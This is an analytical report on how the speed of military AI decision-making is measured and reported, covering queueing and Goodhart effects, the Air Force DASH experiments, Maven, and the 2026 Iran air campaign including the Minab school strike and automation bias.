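Suppose another team finishes ten updates, nine in 10 hours each and one in 500. The mean is 59 hours, but no update took close to that time. The median is 10 hours, which describes the usual case but would be the same if the slow update had taken a year. A useful report gives both, along with the number of cases and the slowest time.

The slow update matters more than its one place in ten suggests. If the team does one update after another, it spends 500 of its 590 hours, or 85 per cent, on the slow one. A commander who asks at a random moment how the current update is going will usually find the team in the middle of it. The average length of the cycle that the commander walks in on is:

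*sum of squared times ÷ sum of times = 250,900 ÷ 590 = 425 hours*

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, applies it to web service failures. In his example, half of the failures last 30 minutes or less and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The operator sees a mean of just over an hour, but the failures customers run into last about six hours on average. By Brooker's formula, roughly half of that time is still to come when the customer arrives. The size of the gap depends on the statistical curve he chose for convenience, but any process with a few very long cases has the same problem.

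The mean of a long-tailed distribution is also a poor guide to trends. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that figures such as "mean time to recovery", which engineers have used for years, are poorly suited to decisions or trend analysis. If each update in the example has a one-in-ten chance of taking 500 hours, about 35 per cent of batches of ten will contain no slow update and have a mean of 10 hours. The team could then report an 83 per cent improvement on 59 hours when nothing had changed. About a quarter of batches will contain two or more slow updates and have a mean of at least 108 hours.

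### Amdahl's law and the slowest stage

The radar team now buys an AI tool that makes analysis ten times faster. Analysis falls from 30 hours to 3, and the whole cycle from 100 hours to 73. The seller can truthfully advertise a tenfold gain, although the cycle is only 1.37 times as fast.

Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the improved stage took up a fraction *p* of the original time and is now *s* times faster, then:

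*speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Here *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.73. Even if a tool finished the analysis instantly, the cycle would still take 70 hours.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose paper (Amdahl, 1967) contains no equation. He argued against the idea that many processors working in parallel would soon replace the single fast one. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. Extra processors could not shorten that part, so he concluded that the effort spent on them would be wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

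For the radar team, cutting classification from 40 hours to 10 would save as much time as making analysis instantaneous. Once the AI tool is in place, classification takes up 55 per cent of the remaining time, and a second tenfold improvement in analysis would save less than three hours. Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's renamed AI office, made a similar point about Maven when he told Congress that the best image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides and disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026).

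The formula works only if the stages follow one another. If security staff let cleared engineers start the analysis during classification, the 30 hours of analysis would fit inside the 40 hours of classification. The cycle would fall to 70 hours without any AI, and a faster analysis tool would then save no time.

It also assumes a fixed amount of work. Engineers with a tool ten times faster might examine ten times as many recordings in the same 30 hours and produce a better update. The cycle time would stay the same, and a manager looking only at that figure would conclude that the tool had failed.

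### Little's law and the queue for approval

More often, people use a faster tool to turn out more recommendations, and somebody has to check them. The relation between cases in progress, throughput and latency shows what happens next. Its usual name is Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

*L = λW*

Here *L* stands for cases in progress, *W* for latency and *λ* (lambda) for the rate at which cases arrive, which equals throughput in a steady process. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof, which starts from the total time that all cases spend in the system. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number of cases present, and dividing it by the number of cases gives the average wait. The law holds because a case in the queue adds to the count and to its own waiting time simultaneously. It is exact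 for any finite period that begins and ends with the system empty, regardless of the order in which people handle cases or how unevenly cases arrive.

Suppose one officer must sign off the radar team's updates before testing and can handle four a day. Engineers used to propose three a day, so updates rarely waited. With the AI tool they propose five. The queue grows by one a day and reaches 20 updates after 20 days. At four a day, a new update then waits five days, or 120 hours. Its cycle will take 73 + 120 = 193 hours, almost twice as long as before the team bought the tool.

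The team's own report would be slow to show this. The 80 updates that the officer has signed off by day 20 waited two days on average, because the early ones hardly waited at all. The average cycle time for those 80 would be 121 hours, but a new update would take 193. The officer who reports the cycle time should therefore also state how many cases are waiting and how old they are.

Delays would begin even before arrivals exceeded four a day, because updates come in bunches and an officer who is nearly always busy has no spare time to clear them. With throughput fixed at four a day, Little's law implies that the wait can shorten only if fewer updates are in the queue. The engineers could send only the four most important each day. Otherwise the Navy would have to add a second officer or ask the first to work faster. Handling five updates in an eight-hour day instead of four would cut the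 time for each from two hours to 96 minutes.

Software engineers who use AI have the same problem. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) reports that the time they save in writing code often goes into auditing and verifying it.

### Time to a correct effect

So far every update has counted as a success. Suppose that, with the AI tool, 20 per cent of the team's cycles end in an update that misidentifies the radar, and that the team must then start again. Each attempt takes 73 hours. One in five updates needs a second attempt, one in 25 a third, and so on, which adds up to:

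*time to a correct effect = time per cycle ÷ (1 − error rate) = 73 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 91 hours*

A manager under pressure to reduce cycle time now cuts the test stage from 8 hours to 1. The measured time drops by seven hours to 66. But with less testing, the share of wrong updates rises to 30 per cent, and the time to a correct effect becomes 66 ÷ 0.7, or about 94 hours, which is three hours longer than before. The cut would have saved time only if errors had stayed below about 28 per cent.

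This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the one before, that the team notices errors at once, that a wrong update does no harm in the meantime, and that every wrong update sends the team back to the beginning. The result is sensitive to the last assumption and to how quickly the team notices errors.

| Hours to a correct effect, if | 8-hour test, 20% errors | 1-hour test, 30% errors |
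|---|---|---|
| the whole cycle repeats | 91 | 94 |
| only analysis and testing repeat | 76 | 68 |
| the whole cycle repeats, and crews take 100 hours to notice an error | 116 | 137 |
| only analysis and testing repeat, and crews take 100 hours to notice | 101 | 111 |

Less testing is faster in the second row, where errors show immediately and are easy to fix. Many software companies work under roughly those conditions, which may help explain one of DORA's best-known findings. Harvey reports that speed and stability rise together for most teams, and that the best teams do well on both. He recommends small changes, which are easier to understand and to recover from when they fail.

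That is good evidence against assuming that every gain in speed reduces accuracy. It applies less well to a patrol aircraft, because a web company can see a fault within minutes and restore yesterday's version, but a crew may not learn that its software has mislabelled a radar until the aircraft next encounters one. If the wrong label leads someone to fire on a friendly ship, the harm does not appear in the table.

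Repeats may not be independent either. If the recording is too faint for the tool to identify, running the tool again will give the same wrong answer. The team may then not reach a correct update until an aircraft makes a better recording, even though the formula gives a figure of 91 hours.

Harvey pairs DORA's speed measures with the share of software releases that need urgent repair and the share that are unplanned fixes. DORA added the second share in 2024 to test whether the first was a good guide to how much work teams have to redo. The pairing matters more now that programmers use AI. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, in which greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput and less stable software. A survey cannot prove that AI caused either, but a team that tracked only throughput would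 have missed the instability.

### Goodhart's law

The manager who cut testing was responding to a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that measures of money stopped working as guides once central banks targeted them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

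*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies mathematically when the law holds, by examining the discrepancy between a measure and the goal it stands for. A unit can score well because it has done well or because the discrepancy happens to be large. A top score is still likely to reflect good work if huge discrepancies are very rare, but if they are fairly common, the highest scores come mainly from the discrepancy. Pushing the measure further is then either useless for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of the law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

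Their proof assumed that the goal and the discrepancy were independent, which is doubtful in an organisation where the worst-performing units have the most reason to adjust their figures. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of the goal and the discrepancy are both rare, but they also construct a case with frequent extreme discrepancies in which too much optimisation backfires.

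Nobody has published the data needed to apply these theorems to MTTE. Cycle times do allow large discrepancies, though, because a change of definition can remove a day from the figure in an afternoon. The radar team, starting from 73 hours, has several ways to report a better number without getting correct updates to aircraft any sooner:

| What the team does | Reported time | What would expose it |
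|---|---|---|
| starts the clock when the recording reaches shore | 51 hours | the original capture times |
| takes on more easy cases | 43 hours | separate figures for easy and hard cases |
| counts small changes of settings as effects | 12 hours | a minimum size for an effect, fixed in advance |
| cuts testing to one hour | 66 hours | error and rework rates |

The second row assumes that half of the updates are for familiar radars and take 23 hours each, and half are for new radars and take 123. If updates for familiar radars rise to four-fifths of the total, the mean falls to 43 hours, even though neither kind of update gets faster. In the third row, the team makes nine five-hour settings changes for every full update.

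### What happened to waiting times

The VA set a target of 14 days for a first primary care appointment and counted waiting times toward staff bonuses and pay rises. Its Phoenix hospital reported an average wait of 24 days. Inspectors sampled 226 veterans and found an average of 115 days, according to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014). Some schedulers had started the clock late by entering the hospital's next free date as the date the veteran had asked for, which made the recorded wait zero.

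Other VA clinics did the same. One scheduler told VA OIG (2017) that her supervisor had instructed her to enter dates this way or face discipline. At a clinic in southern Arizona, VA OIG found that 76 per cent of appointments over nine months showed a wait of zero days, and that managers had improperly directed staff to produce that result. Government Executive's *Years After Scandal* (2022) reported that the inspector general was still finding inconsistent start dates in the department's published waits eight years after Phoenix.

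The Navy also plans to reward staff for saving time with generative AI. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes a 2026 memorandum, signed by Wagner and Fanelli, on measuring the time saved. Fanelli explained that people note the time they regularly save and then "extrapolate" from it. A competition will recognise whoever achieves the "greatest measurable time savings". This gives staff a reason to try the tools, and Fanelli wants them to put the saved hours to good use. But a clerk who estimates how long a report would have taken without AI supplies the baseline as well as the result, and the competition gives the clerk a reason to overestimate.

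Targets can still do some good. The health services in England and Wales had broadly similar funding and goals but governed their hospitals differently, which allows a rare comparison. LSE's *Improving public services* reports that by 2002 waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. The research it describes found that strong incentives improved reported performance but also led to attempts to game the targets. English ambulance services had to meet response-time targets, and Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that controllers sent out vehicles and then stood down one in four before it arrived. Patients with less urgent needs were not covered by a target and sometimes waited several hours.

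*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* says that when an organisation reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real improvement from gaming. The Phoenix inspectors could tell the difference because they chose their own sample of patients and recalculated each wait. An auditor could do the same for MTTE by drawing a few hundred recordings at random and tracing what happened to each one from capture onward, if the Navy keeps the original timestamps.

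## What the reported speed gains show

As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the government has audited the speed figures that American officials quote for military AI. Most of the figures come from the people who run the programmes or sell the software. Some include details that help a reader assess them, such as a baseline or the share of results that were correct.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

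The most quoted figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for the Georgetown University research centre CSET. It reports that a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps began trying out Maven in 2020 and developed it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers search for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They start with simulations and work up to live fire at practice targets.

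This compares staff numbers. If 20 people handle as many targets in a day as 2,000 once did, each person handles a hundred times as many, but the force may not be striking any target sooner. Probasco does not specify which kind of performance the corps matched. The study is based on interviews with people who built or used the system and on a visit to one exercise, and it gives no error rate.

The 2003 cell is also an awkward baseline. It worked in a war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Its reputation as the most efficient in American military history does not show that it was accurate, and none of the fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders during that invasion killed the intended person. The headcounts may also not cover the same jobs. The corps's 20 people do not include the engineers, from at least 21 companies, who built Maven's software and revised it in 90-day rounds. When a change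 in the weather made an algorithm less reliable, soldiers asked the developers to fix it.

The gain is probably still large. Even if a fair count came to 200 people, the corps would have cut the staff by 90 percent, and a smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a second CSET study, takes "20 do the work of 2,000" as established and looks for other tasks that could improve as much. It chooses ammunition resupply for artillery units and the daily planning of air missions. The tools it proposes for these tasks do not exist yet. The main obstacle it found is access to data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

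Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Nobody has reported reaching this goal. One targeting officer estimated being able to approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. That is closer to a measurement of speed, but it is one person's impression of one step, and it does not show whether the faster approvals were as sound.

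The Army's earlier claim that it had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds came from Project Convergence, a series of trials that began in the Arizona desert in 2020. The Army measured this on a test range, where hitting the wrong target would have harmed nobody. The trial suggests that connected machines can pass a target to a gun within seconds when the network works and nobody doubts what the target is.

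### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has come closer to a proper test. In 2025 it ran three short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), each on one step in managing an air battle. Private companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for each step, and the Air Force compared the software's results with those of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In May 2026 a follow-up called MASH linked the three steps.

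| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | decide what could be done about an object | time not published | seven times faster | errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | match weapons to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | "on par" officially, but a general had doubts |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | plan a whole action | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute | best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
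| MASH, May 2026 | all three steps | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time | no figure |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian crews ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), written by an Air Force press officer, reports that the average decision time fell to a seventh of what it was without the software. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But the unaided run came first, so the crews had more practice by the time they received the software. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

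#### Three speeds from one experiment

Officials and reporters gave different figures for the speed gain in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, gave reporters the times in the table. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also accounted for the number of options and arrived at 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were sixteen times faster. That would cut 16 minutes to one, so he may have included the time people took to read the options and choose one, but he did not explain the figure. An airman who took part said the task took about ten minutes without the machines, which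 would lower all of these ratios.

The 400 figure is the least useful of them, because a commander carries out only one option at a time and gains little from a long list. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours. The software ranked its options, so a person would look at the top few, and most of the other 290 or so would be of no use.

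#### Doubts about validity

Officials also gave different accounts of how accurate the DASH 2 results were. The department's account put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", but Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. Noticing that kind of error takes expertise, unlike an obvious mistake such as sending tanks on an air mission.

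Both accounts could be true, because "on par" means little unless the Air Force also publishes how often people were wrong. The department gives one absolute figure, which is that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude blamed the schedule, which gave the companies only two weeks to write their software. He expected later versions to improve, but wanted a person to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

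Claude's comments appeared within days of the department's press release, which quoted a colonel saying that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The release described the software as fast and as accurate as people, but did not mention clouds.

#### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

DASH 3 gave the most striking result, because the best software was both faster than people and more often right. The task was to plan a whole action, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base, including the refuelling, jamming and intelligence support. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

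Dividing each time by the share of valid plans, as for the time to a correct effect, gives about 40 minutes for people and one minute for the best tool. On these figures, counting errors doubles the tool's speed advantage, from 19 times as fast to 38 times. These results are the clearest public evidence that speed can increase without a loss of accuracy.

But the comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' results, and a commander choosing software before a war would not know which tool would perform best. The published accounts also omit the number of plans used to calculate the percentages. A crew that needs 19 minutes for each plan finishes about three in an hour, so the 48 per cent may be based on a small number of plans.

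Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems concerned a drifting warship or a strange radio signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details that the software retained.

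The winning company had also done a lot of work before the timing began. It put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. With a real headquarters' data, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance or the weapons changed, and the one-minute figure does not include the time this takes.

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. This is a significant omission from a test of whether the software had improved, because clouds had exposed the weakness that Claude described in DASH 2.

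The software's published time also covers only producing the plans. If an officer took ten minutes to check each plan, whether a person or a machine made it, and sent back the bad ones, people would need 29 ÷ 0.48, or about 60 minutes, for each valid plan. The best tool would need 11 ÷ 0.97, or about 11 minutes, making it just over five times as fast as people rather than 38 times. Checking could also be unreliable on problems this unfamiliar, because battle managers who get their own plans right about half the time may not spot the errors in the software's. Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's battle management programmes, prefers narrow uses for this reason. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that in such uses staff still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like.

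Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing options is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can execute.

#### A smaller gain over a longer task

MASH covered three of those steps in sequence, using software from different companies. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, on his team's speed. The team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and a week later it could finish five or six in that time. This gain is far smaller than 120-fold or 400-fold, but Sochia was describing the whole job, including the part that people do, so it is a better guide to what a headquarters might notice.

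It is also one captain's recollection after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again reports a faster kill chain, for a later DASH, but gives no times and no share of valid plans. The Air Force does have such data, because its researchers' software showed participants measurements of every trial as they worked.

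### Updating underwater drones and scheduling submarines

Figures for the adaptation cycle are rarer. The best-documented ones are for Project AMMO. Domino says it can now retrain the project's mine-recognition models in six days and install them in another six.

The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, have given a similar figure. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that they used the new system at an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut the time to update a model by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. ExecutiveBiz quotes Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme officer, as saying that crews at the exercise collected sensor data, engineers trained new models on it, and the updated models went back to the operators. AMMO is therefore stronger evidence than a vendor's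 claim alone, because a government customer saw most of the cycle completed.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives two weeks each for retraining and installation, while the company now gives six days. The company may have improved the process between the two statements. The government's six months refers to updating a model, but Domino counts six months for installation alone and another twelve for retraining.

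Much of the old delay came from scheduling rather than from training models. Domino explains that the Navy used to update the drones' software only when they came in for maintenance, so a finished model had to wait until then. The project separated the two schedules. This was a real improvement that any organisation with the same arrangement could copy, but better AI would not have produced it.

None of these accounts states how many mines the updated models find or how often they mistake a rock for a mine. A model retrained in six days on a small set of new sonar images could be worse than the one it replaces. The Navy could settle this by running the old and new models on the same recordings, with mines in known places, and publishing both detection rates.

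The Navy has also reported that software cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. The task was drawing up production schedules at a shipbuilder, so the figure does not measure the speed of decisions in combat. It also compares 160 hours of labour, which 16 planners could finish in ten hours, with ten minutes of elapsed time. A submarine takes years to build, and having the schedule sooner shortens construction only if workers were waiting for it. The planners may gain more from being able to redo the schedule each time a part arrives late.

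### The air campaign against Iran

The first large figures from combat came from the 2026 war with Iran. After the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours, the total passed 2,000 within days, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Pigman's *AI at war* (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days in a speech reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That averages 342 a day, or 324 excluding the first day.

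#### Targets generated, approved and struck

All of these are counts of targets that US forces struck. Software can speed up the earlier stages without changing that number.

| Stage | What it counts | Public figure for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | objects that software or analysts propose as targets | none |
| Approved | proposals that a commander clears for attack | none |
| Struck | targets that forces attacked | about 1,000 on the first day, 13,000 in 38 days |
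| Struck as intended | attacks that hit the right target with the desired result | none |

The last row is different from the one above it because the first day's total included a school.

A reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day fits none of these rows and appears to come from multiplying two estimates. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. It also cites an anonymous intelligence official who credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five gives 5,000. But the official was describing how fast staff can process targets. At 45 seconds each, eight officers could approve 5,000 in an eight-hour shift. Finding the aircraft and bombs to strike them would be much harder, and the busiest day that officials have reported came to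 a fifth of that number.

The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with a comparison by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign. He described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets struck, American forces hit more than 500 in a comparable period then without Maven, and 1,000 would be at most a twofold gain. Both statements could still be true, because the military had months to prepare its opening strikes in 2003. A limit of 100 a day could be right for targets that staff find and process during a war.

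#### How much of the pace came from AI

In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley told Congress that the AI systems had "enabled" the 13,000 strikes and compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, he says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". These are very different gains. Going from two days to ten seconds, for example, would be about 17,000 times faster, while going from two weeks to four hours would be 84 times faster. Both claims could be accurate if one step takes seconds within a process that takes hours, but Stanley does not identify the step. Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, said that AI can turn "processes" of hours or days into seconds while people decide what to shoot, so the seconds in his account do not include the decision.

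It is reasonable to think that AI helped. Maven had let a small staff do the work of a large one in exercises, every combatant command had it by early 2026, and sustaining a high rate of strikes for 38 days requires continually finding new targets. Stanley also told Defense One, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

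But nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same force would have struck without it. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the systems had produced in the war, and neither it nor Palantir would comment to Pigman on Maven's performance. Pigman writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role.

The first day is weak evidence for AI's contribution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the regular process for planning air missions still needs 72 hours of lead time. Unless the force set that process aside, staff had planned most of the first day's air strikes before the war began, perhaps with help from software, rather than finding and striking 1,000 new targets in 24 hours.

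The later weeks are more informative, because prepared target lists run out and staff must replace them. The pace in those weeks was about a third of the first day's, but nobody attributes the drop to slower software. The force may have run short of worthwhile targets, or of aircraft and munitions. An air force that can fly 200 strike missions a day against two targets each will strike at most 400 targets a day, however many its software proposes. Stanley said after the war that the fighting had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the same problem on the ground, where artillery units that find targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner.

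The Pentagon could work out which of these limits applied by checking whether targets were waiting for aircraft or aircraft for targets. If approved targets piled up while crews rested and ground staff loaded bombs, faster targeting added little to the number of strikes, though it may have let commanders choose better targets. If armed aircraft were waiting for targets, faster targeting directly increased the pace of strikes. Maven handles targets, approvals and strike orders in one system, so it may already hold the times needed to check this.

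### Tokens and user counts

Officials have often quoted usage figures in the absence of figures for results. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that during the campaign, classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38 per cent. Peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes and generates, often a short word or part of a longer one.

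An increase of 4,425 per cent is a 45-fold rise, while the other measures of use less than doubled, probably because each use processed far more text. Stanley told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users, so 20 billion tokens a day would be about 400,000 per user. According to Breaking Defense, a heavy civilian user gets through at most about 250,000. Much of the military total therefore probably came from automated agents and from models reading long documents, with no person following most of it.

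Token counts measure an input. A model might use 20,000 tokens to give an officer a good summary of ten intelligence reports. If the first summary were wrong and the officer asked twice more, the count would triple. A newer model that writes out long chains of reasoning may use ten times as many tokens on the same request, and the extra reasoning may or may not improve the answer. The count would also rise if an agent got stuck repeating a failed search.

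The totals do matter to the people who supply the computing power. Stanley said his biggest fear was whether the department could keep up with demand. A commander whose staff depend on Maven needs to know whether it will slow down when everyone uses it at once, and peak daily token counts help engineers plan for that.

User counts are similarly limited in value. They show how far a tool has spread, which is what the adoption cycle is about, but the published counts are imprecise. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 a year later by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley's figure that month was "over 50 thousand", and he also reported a fourfold increase in users without giving its starting date. As with GenAI.mil, the counts may also include people who signed in only once.

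The counts of users and tokens would not fall if decisions got worse. A headquarters could double both in a month when it approved fewer good targets, took longer over each one and lost ground to an enemy that used no AI.

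## Whether faster decisions are also correct

If the Army reached the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour it hopes for, one officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and 20 officers dividing them equally would have 72 seconds for each. Decisions made that fast can still be right if the software's recommendations are good, or if people can catch the bad ones in the time they have.

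### How long a real check takes

An officer who approves a strike on a building should know where the information came from and how old it is, because this morning's satellite picture and a ten-year-old database entry can appear as the same symbol on a map. The officer also needs to know who occupies the building now, since an enemy headquarters that was once there may have moved. Someone then has to estimate how many civilians the bomb would kill, which depends on the weapon and the time of day. The officer also needs real authority to refuse, because tired staff will approve if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a general.

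All this might take a minute for a missile launcher that a drone is filming in open desert, but it could easily take half an hour for a building in a town. At half an hour each, making 1,000 decisions an hour would require 500 people. That is a quarter of the 2,000-person cell whose work 20 people can do with Maven.

The shortage of time is partly a choice, though. The Army's goal also counts the targets that staff dismiss. If 20 officers dismissed 800 of the 1,000 targets in ten seconds each, they would have more than five minutes for each of the other 200. Real wars are also slower than the goal. The Iran campaign averaged 342 targets a day, and 22 people working eight-hour shifts could spend half an hour on each. Twenty people on the same shifts could have given each of the first day's 1,000 targets half an hour in just over three days. Staff can check buildings on a prepared list before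 a war begins.

### Automation bias

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without enough checking. It also includes overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), even experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice, though less often than inexperienced ones. The study had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45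 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers on a simulated drone mission decided whether a target they had glimpsed was an enemy or a civilian, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, about the same as guessing. The volunteers were not trained officers. They also saw each picture so briefly that they had good reason to doubt their memory, though staff with 72 seconds per target may have similar doubts.

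Training may not help at first. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify an aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives every officer a one-day course could end up with many officers who know just enough about AI to trust it too much.

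Deferring to software is often sensible. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's, so an officer who freely overruled the tool would have made the results worse. But the officer still needs to catch the 3 per cent of plans that are invalid, and few people examine a recommendation closely after thirty good ones.

Accepting the software's output without checking it does more damage when the software is less accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy dropped below 30 per cent. The software has changed since, and the Pentagon has not published newer accuracy figures alongside its claims about speed.

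### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, while children were in class. The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building.

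Nobody has made a final count of the dead. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168. American outlets reported figures from 165, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), to 175.

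President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, ProPublica reports, and the United States was the only country in the war that fired Tomahawks. In May Admiral Cooper, the American commander, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department rejected the mission's report.

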